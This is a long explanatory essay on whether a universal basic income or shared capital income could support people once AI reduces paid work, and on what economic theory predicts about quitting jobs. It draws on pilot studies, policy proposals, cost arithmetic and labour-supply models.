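# Life after wages: would people stop working if a basic income or capital income supported them, and what would give life purpose?

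## What is a post-work society, and who expects one?

A post-work society is one in which most adults do not need a paid job to live. Machines produce most goods and services, and people get their income from something other than wages. People might still teach, cook or repair boats, and some might earn money from doing so. The term does not cover ordinary mass unemployment, in which most people still need wages and many cannot get them.

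Parts of the idea are old. In 1797 the pamphleteer Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen, funded by a tax on inherited land, and in 1967 Martin Luther King Jr. called for a guaranteed income as the direct way to abolish poverty, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that a century of growth would cut the working week to about fifteen hours. In 2016 more than three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a minimum monthly income for every adult, working or not. A giant poster in Geneva had carried the question "What would you do if your income were taken care of?" Earlier advocates mostly wanted to reduce poverty or the cost of welfare, while the newer ones expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take people's jobs, as Nicholson observes in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*.

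### Income that does not come from a job

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, whether or not they work and however much money they have. If Britain paid every adult £400 a month, a cashier and a billionaire would both get £400. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity devoted to the idea, defines UBI in a similar way and sets no amount. Juliana Uhuru Bidadanure, a philosopher quoted in Quartz, says the payment must also be high enough to free people from economic insecurity. The difference matters here because £400 a month would meet the network's definition but let very few people in Britain give up a job.

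Most of the trials that newspapers describe as UBI are guaranteed income pilots, which pay unconditional cash to a selected group for a limited time. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, reports 163 such programmes in the United States, 41 of them active. In the best-known trial, the nonprofit OpenResearch paid about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years.

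Capital income is income from owning things, such as a landlord's rent or a shareholder's dividends. Economists use unearned income as a wider, neutral term for any income that does not depend on working, including dividends, a basic income and a lottery winner's yearly instalments. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If a country's income is $100 and its workers receive $60 of it as pay, the labour share is 60% and the owners of capital receive the other $40.

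In the usual argument for a post-work future, the labour share falls as machines take over more production, and the gains go to the people who "own the robots", as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* puts it. A government could tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income, or spread the ownership so that everyone has some capital income. Most public proposals from 2025 and 2026 are versions of one of these policies.

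### Two ways to stop working

People stop doing paid work in two ways. In a voluntary exit, a person who could go on earning quits because they can afford to, as when an accountant inherits a house and shares and resigns. In displacement, a person loses work because no one will pay enough for it, as when a translator's clients switch to software and no new client offers a rate the translator could live on.

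Evidence about people who choose to stop working does not settle what would happen if jobs disappeared. A lottery prize or a cash pilot raises someone's income without changing the demand for their labour, so researchers can see how firmly recipients hold on to jobs they could afford to leave. A factory closure removes the job and usually much of the income too. Researchers can see how the laid-off workers fare after a loss they did not choose, but have trouble separating the effect of the missing job from that of the missing money. Those who resign after a windfall are probably the ones who liked their jobs least, so their contentment would not imply that a nurse who loved the ward would be content without it. Likewise, unhappiness among the unemployed, who are short of money and surrounded by people with jobs, is weak evidence about someone who left by choice with a secure income.

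In practice the routes can overlap. Suppose AI pushes the wage for some job from $25 an hour down to $6, while a basic income covers the worker's rent and food, and the worker resigns. The employer will record a voluntary departure, but if the worker would have stayed at $25 with the same basic income, the lower wage caused the resignation and the case counts as displacement.

Debates about basic income also conflate working fewer hours, leaving paid work for a time, and leaving it for good. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and their total hours fall by a tenth. All of them may have cut their week to 36 hours. Ten may be away at any given time, to retrain or to care for a parent, with different people taking turns. Or the same ten may have left for good. Data on total hours cannot distinguish these cases, but only the people who left for good have begun a life without paid work.

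Labour force participation, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, only partly measures a decline in work. It doesn't change when people work shorter hours. Someone who loses a job and keeps looking for another still counts, while someone who resigns to live on dividends stops counting at once. So an economy could lose many jobs before participation fell much.

In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) argues that the small cut in weekly hours among OpenResearch's recipients challenges the claim that unconditional payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. It does, but the recipients knew the money would end after three years, and few people give up a career for a three-year payment. The result may not hold for a permanent income.

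### What technology leaders predict

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said in 2023 that "there will come a point where no job is needed". In 2025 he promised "universal high income (not merely basic income)", under which everyone would have the best medical care, food, housing and transport (both remarks are quoted in Quartz). According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Musk expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as few as 10 or 15, and people to have no need to save. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he again presented AI and robotics as the path to abundance for all. Rogelberg notes that Musk has spoken of unconditional payments, usually from the government, but has said little else about how they would work.

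Musk also doesn't distinguish between the two routes out of work, voluntary exit and displacement. The word "optional" suggests voluntary exit, where anyone who wants a job can still have one. But Musk has recommended universal income as the "best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI", as quoted by Nicholson, and that kind of unemployment is displacement. People whom no one will hire cannot choose to work for a wage, however generous their universal income.

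Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has gradually moved away from UBI. He founded OpenResearch and, by Nicholson's account, put $14 million into testing the idea. In 2024 he suggested a variation, "universal basic compute", which Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* describes as giving everyone a slice of a future AI model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate to cancer research. In July 2025, Quartz reported, he was "still kind of excited" about UBI but said that "Universal Basic Wealth" would be better. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, his reason was that people want agency and a stake in the future, which an ownership share could give them and a monthly payment could not.

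OpenAI turned this preference into a company position on 6 April 2026, when it published policy proposals that included a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares now, a stake in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI's own page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presents the ideas as early and exploratory. On 30 April, Altman told Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* that he believed in UBI less than before. According to Weeks's newsletter on the subject, he said that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need" and that collective ownership of computing capacity, company shares or something else would be better. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*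 reports from the same interview that Altman still thought cash payments useful, and in some ways a good idea, but wanted people to share in the gains once AI upsets the balance between labour and capital.

Altman has gone from basic income to capital income. The change may affect whether people keep their jobs less than it seems, since both incomes are unearned, and a person who can live on a dividend is as free to resign as one who can live on a basic income of the same size. It matters more for power. A shareholder may be able to sell shares or vote, and may have an income that rises and falls with profits. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind would make citizens dependent on corporations, and argues that real redistribution needs public legislation and progressive taxes.

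Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company, regards AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", as Rogelberg reports, whereas earlier machines replaced particular jobs. In the essay that Knight quotes, his case for long-term income support depends on displacement being large and permanently lowering the demand for labour. UBI, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, would then be one possible mechanism. People in this scenario lose their work rather than choosing to leave it for something else.

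### What politicians say

Government ministers who have raised the idea are also thinking about job displacement, which they usually expect to be temporary. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the country would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". Rogelberg quotes him as suggesting "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong learning so that people can retrain. Retraining prepares people for other jobs, so his plan is for a society that still runs on paid work.

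Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, suggested in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the response to upheaval in the labour market. According to osna.fm, he also cautioned that people cannot sit at home watching videos endlessly "without going mad". By October he had dropped the phrase "unconditional basic income" as too loaded, but he still wanted to examine the concept and to tax the revenue from AI, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*.

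On 2 November a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI eliminated jobs. Merz said he had been personally wary of the idea for years and that it had many drawbacks, but conceded that AI would change working life so fundamentally that the country would have to think about many of these matters. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* took this as a hint of sympathy, because a plain no was expected from his conservative party, though Merz had expressed only a willingness to think about it. On 1 December the minister Wildberger called the basic-income debate premature, saying Germany must first use AI to create growth and then spend the proceeds on helping people through the change. In the same interview, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, he said he expected many new jobs if growth reached 4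 or 5% a year or more.

### The sceptics

Not everyone expects jobs to disappear. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), considers talk of mass joblessness defeatist, and argues that AI could let more workers take on decisions that now require an expert. His figures give this view some historical support, since about 60% of today's jobs did not exist 80 years ago. Martin Ford, a futurist who has argued for a basic income for more than 15 years, replies that the historical comparison fails because AI, unlike earlier technologies, replaces people's core competence. Quartz, which reports the exchange, also cites Daron Acemoglu, another MIT economist, who compares UBI to the "bread and circuses" of the Roman and Byzantine empires. He sees it as a handout that placates people instead of giving them economic opportunity and political agency.

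Others accept that jobs may disappear and expect people to suffer without them. Gina Raimondo, who heads RAISE US, an initiative on the AI economy with funding from Altman, Microsoft and Anthropic, has likened UBI to "the end of America". Nicholson, who reports the remark, argues that work gives people purpose, relationships and organisation that no payment can replace, and that polls show most people would rather work. Nicholson also expects UBI to encourage unemployment, but if people value their jobs that highly and know it, few will quit because of a payment. The worry about misery then applies mainly to people who lose their jobs, or who resign and realise too late what the job had given them.

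### Where things stand

AI systems do a growing share of paid tasks, but the 2026 evidence on lost jobs is mixed. American employers attributed 87,000 job cuts to AI between January and May, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) cites at second hand. That is about one in 1,800 of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, and the count relies on the reasons employers chose to give. Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number to appear, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026). Wildberger said in October that companies growing with AI were adding jobs, but he did not vouch that this would last. By December he saw the greatest social problem in the hiring of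 young people, which some industries had already slowed. This evidence does not show that a post-work society has arrived, but one could still arrive within Musk's 10 to 20 years.

Two questions remain whichever forecast proves right. If a basic income, capital income or both gave people enough to live on, would most of them leave paid work for good? And if most people had no job, by choice or because no one would hire them, would their lives lack purpose, and what could provide it?

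## Could a basic income or capital income be large enough to live on?

People can leave paid work for good only if some other income covers their rent and food. OpenResearch paid $1,000 a month in its trial, and many American proposals for a universal basic income use the same sum. That is $12,000 a year, while the federal poverty guideline for a person living alone is roughly $16,000, so a single adult would struggle to live on it without other money. Two adults sharing a flat would have $24,000, slightly above the guideline for a couple, and could both quit if they accepted a meagre life.

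### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults, so the gross cost would be about $3.2 trillion a year. That is nearly 10% of GDP, which is about $33 trillion based on the $4.42 trillion in third-quarter corporate earnings reported in EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). The federal government spent $7.0 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury, and the payment would equal 46% of that. Spending has since grown to an estimated $6.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, based on figures in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that pace, the share would be about 44%. Borrowing the money would be hard because the government already borrowed $1.8 trillion in the 12 months to August, according to CRFB's *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.8 Trillion in August 2026* (2026).

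The gross cost overstates the burden, because many recipients would also pay the taxes that fund the payment. Suppose three people have incomes of $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000. A flat tax of 24% raises $36,000, enough to pay each of them $12,000. The lowest earner pays $4,800 in tax and gains $7,200 overall, the middle earner breaks even, and the highest earner pays $19,200 and loses $7,200 overall. The gross cost is $36,000, but the net cost, the amount transferred between people, is only $7,200. However, the tax also means that all three keep 24 cents less of each extra dollar they earn.

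Net cost rises if people quit their jobs. If the two lower earners stop working and have no other income, the third person must fund all three payments through a 45% tax on their $80,000, and $24,000 of that tax goes to the other two. A low estimate of net cost therefore depends on most recipients continuing to earn, so it is a poor guide to a society in which most have stopped. Governments could reduce the bill by cancelling existing benefits, but someone who loses $9,000 of disability benefit and gains a $12,000 basic income is only $3,000 better off.

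### Sharing out today's capital income

Suppose instead that every adult received an equal share of the country's capital income. The nearest official measure is net operating surplus, what remains of the value businesses produce after employee pay, production taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. It ran at $9.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Gross Domestic Income* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Each adult's share would be about $33,600 a year, or $2,800 a month.

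That figure is too high. The surplus includes the income of self-employed plumbers and shopkeepers, much of which is pay for their work, and the rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves, which nobody can spend. Companies also use part of their profits for tax and reinvestment. If half the surplus reached people as cash, each adult would get about $16,800, close to the poverty guideline. And today's machines earn their owners money largely because people work with them, so capital income would collapse if everyone quit their jobs to live on the $16,800.

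Most people's actual share is far smaller. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. If a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal amounts and everyone else owned none, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9. The median American household has a net worth of roughly $200,000, much of it in its home. Even if the household could invest all of it at 4%, it would earn $8,000 a year.

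### A hypothetical: output doubles and the labour share falls to 20%

In the first quarter of 2026, national income ran at $26.4 trillion a year, according to FRED's *National Income* (2026). Employees' pay, including benefits, was $16.2 trillion in ALFRED's *National Income* (2026), an archive of the same data, so the labour share was about 61%. If output doubled while prices and population stayed the same, and the labour share fell to 20%, workers would receive $10.5 trillion, about a third less than now, and owners would receive $42.2 trillion, at least four times as much as now.

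The doubling of output is plausible. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that pace, output would double in about 16 years, or 32 at the previous quarter's 2.2%. The fall in the labour share is much more speculative.

Suppose every existing investment paid four times what it does now and ownership stayed the same. Someone who needs $40,000 a year could then live without wages by owning about $250,000 of investments that yield 4% today. A minority of Americans have that much, not counting their homes. A more typical household might now earn $80,000 a year from work and $2,000 from $50,000 of savings. Its pay would fall to about $52,000 and its capital income would rise to $8,000, leaving it $22,000 a year poorer and still dependent on its jobs.

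Under equal ownership, each adult's share of the $42.2 trillion would be about $156,000. Even if taxes and reinvestment took two-thirds of that, the remaining $52,000 would let almost anyone stop working. The government could instead leave ownership unchanged and tax owners' income. A UBI of $40,000 for every adult would cost $10.8 trillion, or about 26% of that income in the hypothetical. Today the same payment would cost more than the entire net operating surplus. A payment large enough to replace wages would therefore become affordable only after machines had taken over much of the work, when many people might already have lost their jobs.

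### Would most people end up owning any of it?

In their essay "Capital in the 22nd Century", the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect capital such as chips and robots to take a rising share of income once machines can replace workers. According to Growiec and colleagues, Trammell and Patel think high and progressive taxes on capital may be the only way to limit inequality under widespread automation, because a small number of people own most capital. Growiec and colleagues also take their figures on share ownership from this essay.

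The conclusion depends on how completely machines replace people. Growiec and colleagues model output as a product of physical capital and thinking, neither of which is much use without the other. People or AI can do the thinking. If people must still do some essential tasks, their work becomes the bottleneck, and they keep a stable share of income however good AI becomes at the rest. If AI can do every essential task, human thinking is no longer scarce, and the labour share tends to zero. Almost all income then goes to the owners of physical capital, because chips and robots are harder to copy than AI software, which can run on any available hardware. So the 20% labour share in the hypothetical would occur either during a transition or in an economy where people still do some essential tasks.

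The past rise in capital's share of income does not show that machines have been taking workers' income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who attributes much of that rise to housing and to companies' power to raise prices.

Some ordinary workers could save enough to buy a stake before their wages fell. But in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) describe a point, which they call breakaway, when workers' savings would no longer be needed. Before breakaway, investors rely partly on money that workers save from their wages. Afterwards, saving out of income from machines and AI pays for all the investment that further automation requires. In their model, an economy can move towards breakaway even while an advance in automation lowers output, provided that the advance shifts enough income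 from workers to owners.

Distributing ownership equally once would not keep it equal. In Wossnig's simulation, some households persistently earn better returns than others. If two people each start with $100,000 and reinvest everything, one earning 3% a year and the other 8%, they would have about $243,000 and $1 million after 30 years. Without redistribution, the richest tenth in the simulation holds about 53% of all wealth.

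### Taxing capital or AI

The simplest design leaves companies and shares with their present owners. The government taxes the income from capital and divides the proceeds equally among all adults. US corporate tax revenue is currently far too small to fund the $1,000 monthly payment. It fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), which leaves about $270 billion. Nine months of payments would cost $2.4 trillion. Corporate earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter while tax revenue fell, so rising profits do not guarantee rising revenue.

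Several proposals from 2026 would tax the use of AI. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The businessman Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token. Gabriel Weinberg, head of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, roughly the employer payroll-tax rate, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. Wossnig, who collects these proposals, also reports the commentator Dave Friedman's objections to Cuban's version, which are that companies can change how they count tokens, that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, and that a charge on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones. The 10% surcharge and the 3% levy avoid the problem of falling prices, since they rise and fall with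 what customers pay, but not the problem of foreign competition.

Growiec and colleagues doubt that any tax on AI software would raise much in the long run, because in their model software's share of income shrinks and the money goes to the owners of chips and robots instead. They are more hopeful about taxing that hardware or selling permits to build it. The permit scheme comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which countries cap the production of robots and computing capacity, auction the permits, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Evasion is harder under this scheme because builders must pay before the hardware exists.

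Countries that import their AI face a different problem. If a British firm replaces its clerks with an American model, part of the money that paid them leaves the country as a licence fee. In Wossnig's simulation, that fee comes to about an eighth of output, and taxes on corporate profits, robots and tokens largely miss it; only a levy on domestic sales or on the cross-border payment reaches it. So Britain could lose a great deal of work to AI and not have the kind of owners whom the American proposals would tax.

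### Owning the capital instead

With a public wealth fund, the government buys or receives shares, keeps them, and pays the returns to citizens. OpenAI's policy proposals include one, and Alaska has long paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The difficulty is that, at a 4% return, paying every adult $12,000 a year requires $300,000 of assets per person, or $81 trillion in all, about two and a half times GDP.

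If the US government put 1% of today's GDP, or $330 billion, into a fund every year and reinvested the returns, the fund could pay each adult about $2,700 a year after 30 years at a 4% annual return. At 10%, it could pay about $20,000. A fund built slowly therefore supports a post-work society only if AI makes capital far more profitable than it has usually been and the government starts well before people need the money.

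Universal basic capital gives the claim to individuals. In M. B. Garman's version, large companies give some of their shares to a public fund, which issues everyone an equal number of income-paying "supershares". The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour broad distribution of shares in AI companies as a kind of insurance, because the shares would pay a lot if AI replaced wages and little if AI turned out to be modest and people still had wages. Growiec and colleagues, who survey both schemes, add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings. Otherwise families short of cash would sell to richer ones and ownership would concentrate again. But a share that its owner cannot sell gives less freedom than ordinary property, and starts to resemble a basic income that varies with profits.

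### Keeping up with growth

A fixed payment becomes a smaller share of the economy as output grows. If a UBI starts at 10% of GDP and output grows by 10% a year, the payment falls to 1.5% of GDP after 20 years. It might still buy the same groceries, but its recipients would be far poorer than owners of capital, who would outbid them for well-located homes.

Tying the payment to output does not solve this if nobody funds it. Growiec and colleagues model a UBI that pays out a fixed fraction of total income without a new tax. If the fraction is a fifth, every kind of after-tax income is divided by 0.8 in their model, so a 30% tax on capital is effectively a 12.5% tax, and taxes on wages and AI services shrink in the same way. They conclude that a UBI should instead rise with capital income and be funded by taxes on capital. Universal basic capital needs no such rule, since dividends grow when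 profits do.

Those results assume that physical capital is the scarce input, that AI stays under human control, and that owners pay what they owe. The model also doesn't specify how willing people are to work and save, so it can't show whether a large payment would shrink the economy that funds it. The paper calls a UBI neutral for inequality until its funding is considered, which is true of the dollar gaps between incomes but not of their ratios. If one person has $10,000 and another $100,000, paying each $12,000 more than doubles the poorer person's income and cuts the ratio between them from 10 to about 5.

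In Wossnig's simulation, a state that pays a universal income from too small a tax base has to borrow. Once the interest rate on its debt exceeds the economy's growth rate, the debt grows faster than the economy. With adequate taxes, the state stays solvent and can even build up a public fund from its surpluses. The simulation assumes a simplified economy that always produces at full capacity, so its results illustrate one risk and are not a forecast.

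### A UBI would not slow automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why a basic income might not protect jobs by keeping up consumers' spending, as some people hope it would. In its model, identical companies in one industry each decide how many tasks to give to AI. Suppose a task costs $1 in wages or 30 cents with AI, so automating it saves 70 cents. If the displaced worker replaces only 30% of the lost pay, and used to spend half of any pay on the industry's products, the companies together lose 35 cents of sales. With seven companies sharing the market, the one that automates loses only 5 cents of sales and ignores the 30 cents that the others lose.

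Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so the companies eventually stop automating. With the paper's illustrative costs, they automate 65% of tasks, though all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. A UBI adds the same amount to a company's sales whether it automates or not. The saving is still 70 cents and the company's own lost sales are still 5 cents, so it automates just as much. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because the choice that maximises profit before the tax also maximises profit after it. Giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat. A tax of 30 cents on each automated task would reduce automation to 35%.

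The result holds only if the UBI goes equally to people with and without jobs and comes from general revenue. Payments that go only to displaced workers would replace more of the lost spending and so reduce the excess automation, and the paper states that its finding does not cover every design. The simplest version of the model also holds wages fixed and assumes that company owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Relaxing these assumptions makes the problem smaller but does not eliminate it.

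Two omissions matter more for a post-work society. The model gives free time no value, so it counts every lost job as a loss, even if the worker is glad to leave. It also leaves out people quitting because of the payment. If people did quit, companies would have to offer higher wages and would save more by automating, so a generous UBI could speed up automation.

### Flight, prices and dependence

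Owners may move their capital abroad to avoid a tax, though evidence from existing wealth taxes suggests a modest response. Wossnig cites estimates that each percentage point of tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%, and that a 2% tax shrinks the wealth people declare by about 1.5%. But these estimates come from taxes of a few percent, and a tax that funded everyone's living would be far higher. Governments could coordinate their rates, or base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, as Garman suggests, so that a company could avoid the tax only by giving up its customers there.

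A payment might also raise the price of things that machines cannot make more of. If every tenant in a city has an extra $1,000 a month and the number of homes stays the same, landlords can raise rents and keep part of the money. Taxing rich people to fund the payment does not fully prevent this, because poorer tenants spend more of each extra dollar on rent than a billionaire would. A land tax would recover some of the money, and owners could not avoid it by moving their land abroad. But it could not fund the whole system, since natural resources earn less than 5% of national income (Trammell and Patel, cited by Growiec and colleagues). Building more homes would address the shortage directly.

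The hardest objection to answer is political. Someone who lives on a payment depends on whoever pays it, and Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their profits. Workers can now resist by striking, but a strike would cost owners little if machines did nearly all the work. Supporters of universal basic capital reply that citizens with shares in their own names are harder to cut off than recipients of a government cheque. That is probably true, but shares that nobody may sell exist only by law, and a later parliament could change that law.

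## When does economic theory say people would stop working?

Economists usually treat work as trading free time for money. A person adds hours as long as the next hour's pay is worth more to them than the hour of free time they give up. If even the first hour is not worth it, they don't work.

CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a unit of a free online textbook, describes a student who can earn $90 a day in a shop during a ten-week summer break. The student chooses to work 36 of the 70 days, earning $3,240, and takes the other 34 off. When a benefactor sends $1,000, a day off still costs $90 in lost pay, but the student can afford more days off and takes about 39. The income effect is this change in work that comes from being richer while the wage stays the same.

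A pay rise has two opposing effects. If a superstore offers the student $130 a day, being better off would by itself lead the student to take about 7.5 more days off. But each day off now means giving up $130 in pay, which reduces days off by about 11.5. This response to the higher price of free time is called the substitution effect. Overall, the student works four days more than before.

Money that people receive whether or not they work, and that isn't funded by a tax on wages, has only an income effect. Theory therefore predicts that it will reduce work or leave it unchanged, but doesn't predict the size of any reduction. CORE Econ also describes a student with different tastes who spends the whole $1,000 and works the same 36 days.

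### A worked example

Economists represent tastes with a utility function, which gives a higher number to combinations of income and free time that the person prefers. Take this one:

ln(wh + T) + 1.5 ln(1 − h)

Here h is the share of their available time that the person works, w is what they would earn in a year if they worked all of it, and T is a yearly transfer, such as a basic income. Income is wh + T, and free time is 1 − h. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The 1.5 sets how much the person cares about free time. Suppose the person has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, and w is $100,000, or about $19 an hour.

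Working slightly more raises the income term at a rate of w/(wh + T) and lowers the free-time term at a rate of 1.5/(1 − h). The best choice makes these equal, which gives:

h = 0.4 − 0.6 × T/w

With no transfer, the person works 40 hours a week and earns $40,000. A transfer of $12,000 cuts the week to about 33 hours and earnings by $7,200. Each dollar of unearned income lowers earnings by 60 cents, a marginal propensity to earn of minus 0.6, which is a stronger response than most researchers have measured. The person stops working only when the transfer reaches two-thirds of w, or about $66,700, far more than the $40,000 they earned without it.

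Few employers let people choose their hours so freely. If the only job on offer is 40 hours a week, the person chooses between living on the transfer T with the whole week free and having T + $40,000 with 60 free hours. They quit once the transfer reaches about $34,700, or 87% of their pay. If they could choose their hours, they would keep working 19 hours a week with the same transfer. Fixed hours therefore lead people to quit when they would rather work less, and fewer people would leave for good in a country with plenty of good part-time work.

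In the formula, hours depend only on the ratio of T to w, so a falling wage can make a person stop working just as a rising transfer can. If w drops to $18,000, or about $3.50 an hour, a transfer of $12,000 is enough to make the person stop. Without a transfer, they would still work 40 hours a week after the wage cut, now for $7,200 a year, because being poorer makes them want to work more by exactly as much as the lower wage makes them want to work less.

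Someone who stops working because their wage has collapsed may be much worse off. This person used to earn $40,000 a year for 40 hours a week, and would need about $18,600 a year to be as well off without working. After the collapse, they stop with $12,000 a year in unearned income because working is no longer worthwhile. With the same $12,000 at their old wage, they would have kept working 33 hours a week, so their resignation counts as displacement.

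### Too poor to survive, working, not working

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) adds the cost of staying alive to this choice. People cannot survive if their transfer plus the most they could earn falls short of that cost. Those who can survive only by working do it out of need. Once the transfer alone covers survival, people work by choice, and only if the wage is above a threshold called the reservation wage. This equals the value of the first bit of free time they would give up, divided by the value of an extra dollar to someone living on the transfer alone. A larger transfer makes the extra dollar less valuable, so the reservation wage rises.

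In the worked example, the reservation wage is 1.5 times the part of the transfer left after paying for survival. Suppose survival costs $8,000 a year. With no transfer, the person works about 45 hours a week when w is $100,000 and about 67 hours when it is $18,000. At $8,000 they work all 100 hours, and below that wage they cannot survive. So without a transfer, falling wages lead first to longer hours and then to destitution, not to more leisure.

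With a transfer of exactly $8,000, the person works 40 hours a week at any wage, because the transfer covers only survival. With $12,000, they stop working only when w falls below $6,000, compared with $18,000 without the survival cost. A basic income that barely covers survival would therefore not lead many people to stop working.

### Who should stop first

Korinek and Juelfs also ask how a planner who cares equally about everyone would share out work and income. Suppose two people have the tastes in the worked example, and by working all the time one can produce $100,000 a year and the other $60,000. Without machines, the planner has the more productive person work 52 hours a week and the other 20, and gives each an income of $32,000. Once machines produce $20,000 per person, the more productive person works 40 hours, the other stops working, and each gets $40,000. Once machines produce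 about $66,700 per person, neither works.

The less productive person stops first because the others lose the least output when that person stops working. The less productive person then ends up better off than the more productive one, with the same income and no job. When people differ in how much they like their work, the planner first lets those with both low productivity and low job satisfaction stop. Welfare systems that require people to work for benefits do the opposite, putting the most pressure on people whose work pays least.

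This result describes what would be best, assuming the planner knows everyone's productivity and nobody hides it to avoid work. People choosing freely would stop in a similar order if they all had the same unearned income. In the example, the $60,000 worker quits at a transfer of $40,000, well before the other worker does. But unearned income is very unequal, so today a talented heir can stop while a cleaner with no savings can't. Pay is also a doubtful measure of what someone's work is worth to others. If care assistants quit, for example, society might lose more than their wages suggest.

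### When a job gives more than pay

In these examples, work is only a sacrifice. Korinek and Juelfs add amenities, such as purpose and company, which come with the hours worked. If the person in the worked example enjoys the job enough to offset half the value of their first free hour, they quit only when the transfer reaches about $133,300, instead of $66,700. If the job is unpleasant to the same degree, they quit at about $44,400. If enjoyment offsets the full value of that hour, they never quit, however large the transfer, and would work a little even for no pay.

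Korinek and Juelfs believe that less than their wages would compensate most employees for losing their jobs. They cite a Gallup survey in which about 65% of American employees were not engaged or were actively disengaged at work. This is weak support, because a warehouse worker who finds the job dull may still value the colleagues and a reason to get up in the morning.

The political economist Julian Jacobs puts a price on these things. In *What is Work For?* (2026), the value of having a job is αM + N_W. M is pay, N_W is the non-monetary value of work, and α is how much one more dollar is worth to the person, which lets the formula add money to things that are not money. The value of not working is αT + N_NW, where T is the transfer and N_NW is the purpose, company and standing that the person would have without the job. The reservation transfer, T*, is the payment that makes the two equal:

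αM + N_W = αT* + N_NW

Subtracting N_NW from both sides and dividing by α gives:

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

Suppose a teacher earns $40,000 a year and values each $1,000 at one point. If the job gives them 20 points beyond the pay, and life without it would give them 12, they would need $48,000 a year to leave, so T* is $48,000. A call-centre worker with the same pay, who gets 10 points from the job and would get 15 from life without it, would leave for $35,000. If AI eliminated the teacher's job and the government replaced all of their pay, the teacher would still be worse off by the equivalent of $8,000 a year.

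Jacobs divides the non-monetary value of work into the meaning of the work itself, workplace community, and status. Community and status are easier to replace than meaning. A person with free time and a secure income can see more of friends and family, or start a business that brings more prestige than the old job. A teacher can get the satisfaction of teaching only by teaching, though they might still do it unpaid.

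The formula has no separate term for free time, so it gives someone who works only for money a T* equal to their full pay. Most such workers would accept less in exchange for free time, as the person in the worked example did at 87%. In Jacobs's survey, the median worker of this type would have quit for 70% of their salary. The formula fits these workers only if free time counts as part of N_NW.

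The value of a dollar also changes as people get richer. If that value, α, halves while pay stays the same, the teacher's price rises from $48,000 to $56,000 and the call-centre worker's falls from $35,000 to $30,000. Getting richer would then widen the gap between people who like their jobs and people who don't, and the average might not show either change.

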